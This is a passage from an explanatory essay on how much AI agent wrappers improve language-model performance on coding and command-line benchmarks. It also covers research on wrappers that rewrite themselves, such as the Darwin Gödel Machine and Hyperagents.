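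Herd reassessed his forecast after the first reasoning models appeared. Chain of thought had worked less well by default than he expected. He argued that people rely on step-by-step thinking but don't write it down often enough for a model to learn the skill from ordinary text, so it took specialised training. He also hadn't foreseen that agents would have so much trouble reading web pages without vision, or that developers would be keener to build better models than better agents. He still expected agents built on language models to progress quickly.

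This is a significant concession because Herd's original claim was about what a script could do without changing a model's weights. He had identified a real weakness in the models of 2023, but the largest improvement in their reasoning came from changing the weights.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop o1, expects training to replace much more of the wrapper. In a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he predicted that scaffolds would "eventually be washed away by scale". He gave the example of the elaborate systems engineers had built to get reasoning out of GPT-4o through many calls. He said reasoning models made these systems unnecessary and often did worse inside them than when given the question directly. Brown accepted that wrappers were useful at the time and that a company benefiting from one should use it, but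 he advised against spending six months on something the next model might replace.

Brown's example is good evidence about prompts that make a model think, but weaker evidence about the rest of a wrapper, because training can't put an agent's last 50 actions or the contents of a customer's files into the weights beforehand. Even GPT-6 Astra gained 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a wrapper that kept its earlier reasoning. A model may also have to be larger to learn to do a wrapper's work itself, since Gai and colleagues show that a model that can carry out every step of a wrapper's procedure may still be unable to represent the whole procedure.

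### Narrower gaps on software issues

If models increasingly do what wrappers used to do for them, the advantage of an elaborate wrapper over a minimal one should shrink. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this trend in public results on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many percentage points higher each of three fuller wrappers scored than the minimal mini-SWE-agent.

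| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Gain from SWE-agent | 9.6 | 4.1 | Not given |
| Gain from OpenHands | 13.6 | 5.5 | Not given |
| Gain from a loop with shell and editing tools | 10.4 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

Some narrowing is inevitable as scores rise, because fewer unsolved tasks remain. But the gains from the fuller wrappers also shrink in log-odds, from 0.57 to 0.25 for OpenHands and from 0.43 to 0.27 for the loop with tools.

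The survey by Guo and colleagues shows a similar trend over a longer period. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the wrapper, a spread of 15.6 points. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and the 73.2% came from Opus 4. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% with OpenHands, a difference of four issues out of 500.

These results come from several sources, and their reasoning settings don't always match. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with extended thinking and 74.4% in the same wrapper with medium reasoning. The wrappers in the comparison also changed over the years. Anthropic reports 80.9% for Opus 4.5 in its own wrapper, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference comes from the wrapper's design rather than additional computing.

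The best wrapper for GPT-4o was Agentless, which has no self-directed loop and instead takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. With Opus 4.5, a script of about 100 lines that left nearly every decision to the model did almost as well as a full agent framework. This is what we would expect if models were absorbing executive function, because Opus 4.5 could decide the order of work itself instead of relying on a programmer to set it in advance.

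Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment on 300 issues from SWE-bench Pro. They tested five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of increasing strength, running each in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, the fuller coding agent. With the Qwen models, OpenCode's advantage fell fairly smoothly, from 6.0 points for the weakest to 2.7 for the strongest. With the DeepSeek models, OpenCode had hardly any advantage for R1, a larger one for the intermediate models, and almost none for V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

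The Qwen gap shrank by only ten issues, so luck could explain much of it. For DeepSeek, Hu and colleagues suggest that a very weak model can't make good use of a complicated wrapper and a strong model can solve many of the issues without one, so the models in between benefit most.

### Weak models and harder tasks

A wrapper can help even a very weak model if ordinary code makes the decisions. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a wrapper for models of one to nine billion parameters that run on a laptop. The wrapper accepts the model's report that a task is finished only if the files it was supposed to produce pass a check. It also detects repeated actions and tracks time and context.

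A Gemma model of about two billion parameters scored 0.821 in the Mingbird wrapper and 0.271 in the best of three other wrappers. Of its 54 runs in those other wrappers, 53 stopped within two minutes, although the budget allowed at least 90, and 31 scored zero.

The comparison is biased towards Mingbird, because its developers also designed the tests and the rival wrappers were built for large cloud models. A narrower experiment, on 18 tasks that played no part in Mingbird's design, is more convincing. Switching off five of its six end-of-run checks lowered the score by 0.152, and putting the same instructions in the prompt did not make up the difference. So a check that the program enforces can help small models even when a reminder in the prompt does not.

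Model-run supervision shows the opposite pattern. *Harness-Zero* (2026) tests a wrapper in which a second call to the same model reviews every proposed step and can replace it. Across four models, the wrapper did better relative to an automatically optimised program as the models got stronger. The weakest model replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good. The reviewer's guidance also mattered. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 33.0% in mini-SWE-agent, 32.3% with a reviewer that had no special guidance, and 57.0% with one given guidance developed from earlier runs.

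A better model needs less help with easy tasks, but it can also use kinds of help that a weaker one can't. Hu and colleagues found this when they tested agents on harder work than repairing issues. In ProgramBench, an agent must write an entire program, often tens of thousands of lines long, that behaves like an existing program, which the agent can run. In a sample of 70 of these tasks, only the newest models in each family, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did consistently better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On GitTaskBench, a varied set of 54 tasks that use existing code repositories, OpenCode also helped only once the models were fairly strong.

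Hu and colleagues built the NanoHarness wrapper by adding parts to mini-SWE-agent. Results on all 200 ProgramBench tasks show how much the strongest models gained.

| Wrapper | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9% | 45.1% |
| NanoHarness | 50.3% | 51.4% |
| OpenCode | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Claude Code | 52.3% | 52.8% |

The part of NanoHarness that raised scores most on its own was a set of helpers for studying the existing program's behaviour, comparing the two programs and reviewing the result. These helpers added 5.9 points for Qwen and 4.5 for DeepSeek. Better file tools added 4.6 and 3.5. Helpers with generic roles, such as architecture design, lowered both scores, and so did compressing the context. A to-do list gave only a small gain.

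Records of the runs show that the successful helpers changed how often the model tried out the original program. While copying the data-processing program jq, Qwen in mini-SWE-agent tried out the original 133 times, ran short of budget and passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness, it did this 43 times and passed 68%. With the calendar program calcurse, the plain loop stopped after three trials and passed 62%, while NanoHarness ran 45 trials and passed 75%. This is the kind of monitoring Herd had in mind, although the helpers were specialised for this benchmark and would need redesigning for a different kind of job.

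Hu and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode throughout, so their experiment compares models of different strength but does not test Brown's prediction about reasoning models. With thinking on, the advantage on ProgramBench might be smaller.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, provides some evidence about newer models in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues compared the public scores of each model in different wrappers:

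| Core model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent | 49.6% in Codex CLI | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% in Terminus 2 | 78.4% in SageAgent | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% in Claude Code | 76.4% in Meta-Harness | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% in Gemini CLI | 80.2% in TongAgents | 1.02 |

The spread between the best and worst entries did not shrink with the newer models. But the entries come from a public leaderboard, where the range tends to widen as more teams submit results. The best teams may also have tuned their wrappers to the tasks, and prompts and budgets differ between entries.

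Codex CLI's advantage over Terminus 2 shrank as the model improved. Switching from Terminus 2 to Codex CLI raised GPT-5's score by 14 points, from 35.2% to 49.6%, but raised GPT-5.2's by only nine, from 54.0% to 62.9%. The overall spread between wrappers stayed wide because developers kept writing new ones for the new models. Brown could therefore be right about any particular wrapper but wrong about wrappers in general.

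### A wrapper's lead in months

By the same figures, the better wrapper was worth roughly three months of OpenAI's progress on this benchmark. It added 14 points to GPT-5, while replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2, released about four months later, added 19 points in Terminus 2. GPT-5.2 in Terminus 2 therefore scored higher than GPT-5 in the better wrapper, so someone who had built that wrapper in August 2025 would have lost the whole lead by December unless they also put GPT-5.2 in it.

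Record scores can also be used to measure how long a newer model takes to overtake a wrapped one. Johan Land's system, a wrapper around existing models, scored 72.9% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 only days before Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. Google's AI co-mathematician, an agent for mathematical research, scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. Astra's score comes from a corrected set of problems, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The lead lasted four months at most, since another model could have passed 48% before Astra did.

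Neither record shows how much the wrapper contributed. Measuring this would require the core model's own score at the same budget, and a system that combines several models has no single core model to test. The newer competitor may also use a wrapper, since some products sold as models may run several attempts in parallel and combine them before answering. In that case, part of its higher score would come from the wrapper.

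The lead can be much longer when measured by price, at about two years in the most extreme case that Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether wrappers have improved over time. More powerful models might design tools as they need them and stop depending on advanced wrappers, but the researchers think wrappers are more likely to stay important or become more so.

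They expect large developers to benefit partly because a company can train its model inside its own wrapper and then adapt the wrapper to the model. Such a pair might stay ahead of anything an outsider could build around the same model, but they can't show that this has happened. The Terminal-Bench figures cast doubt on it, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored lowest in their own developers' wrappers.

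### Wrappers that rewrite themselves

A wrapper is a program, and language models can write programs, so a wrapped model can try to improve its own wrapper. If the improved version is also better at making improvements, the gains could compound without any change to the model's weights.

The Self-Taught Optimizer, by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, was an early attempt to make a wrapper improve itself. One program, the improver, uses a language model to write programs for other tasks. The system also revises the improver and judges each revision by the quality of the programs it produces. An improver that scores higher on those tasks isn't always better at rewriting itself, which limits how much the system can gain by repeating the process.

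Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tried to avoid that problem by making programming the task, so that an agent which got better at its job should also get better at editing itself. The core model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the search worked as follows:

1. The archive starts with one simple agent, which has a command line and a tool for viewing and replacing whole files.
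2. A fixed program picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
3. That agent examines the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
4. The program tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified, up from 20%. It had acquired tools for viewing particular lines and replacing short passages. It also made several attempts at a task and used another model call to choose among them, so some of the gain probably came from using more compute.

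Two other versions of the experiment tested whether the agents' self-improvement mattered. When the original agent made every modification, progress soon tapered off. When the program kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, a bad change made later progress harder. The full system did better than both, which is some evidence that improved agents were better at making improvements.

The best agent also worked with models that had played no part in the search:

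| Core model | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The original agent was a very poor starting point, so the 40-point gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak evidence that better models get more from the same wrapper. The same model scored 52.8% on the full benchmark in mini-SWE-agent, which is also very simple. The evolved agent beat that by about seven points, but the loop with shell and editing tools scored higher than both, at 63.2%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved agent's 50% was within the range of scores for wrappers that people had designed. The search reproduced good engineering practice, and one run took about two weeks and a lot of paid model use.

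The gain also depended on which tasks the search used to choose its agents. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the best agent improved from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Gains transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the original agent's score, while the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have improved the agents further, and they think the core model's ability limits the whole process.

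According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), one successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and another, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its tools while working on a task. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether improvements compound. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure wrote the instructions for each improvement, whereas a hyperagent can rewrite that procedure as well.

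On Polyglot, this extra freedom produced gains about as large as the original system's, without a procedure designed specifically for coding. Hyperagents had a clearer advantage in reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, where it did much better than earlier self-improving systems, including on test tasks that the search had not used. After developing on those two kinds of task, the part of the system that makes improvements was still effective at producing agents that grade olympiad mathematics, which it had not worked on.

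The hyperagents' improvements to their own procedure included a persistent memory and a way of tracking performance. Herd had proposed similar functions in 2023, but the hyperagents' search arrived at them because they helped. This is the best evidence so far that a fixed model can get better at improving its wrapper. However, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results, which come from a limited set of benchmarks with frozen models, don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

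An agent's average score can also rise while it becomes less able to solve hard problems. *Elicitation or Expansion* (2026) separates how reliably an agent solves a problem in one attempt from how many problems it can solve at least once in up to 128 attempts. In one case, automatically optimising the wrapper raised the overall single-attempt score but left the agent less able to solve the harder problems than it had been with the original wrapper. A search that keeps whichever wrapper has the best average could repeat this over many rounds, making the agent more reliable on easy tasks while it loses the ability to solve difficult ones.

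Other work changes the model as well as the wrapper. *HELIX* (2026) proposes doing both in a cycle, and it describes a related system that adapts the wrapper using records of its runs while training the model across several wrappers. If the gains from such systems do compound, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement a wrapper could have achieved without the training.
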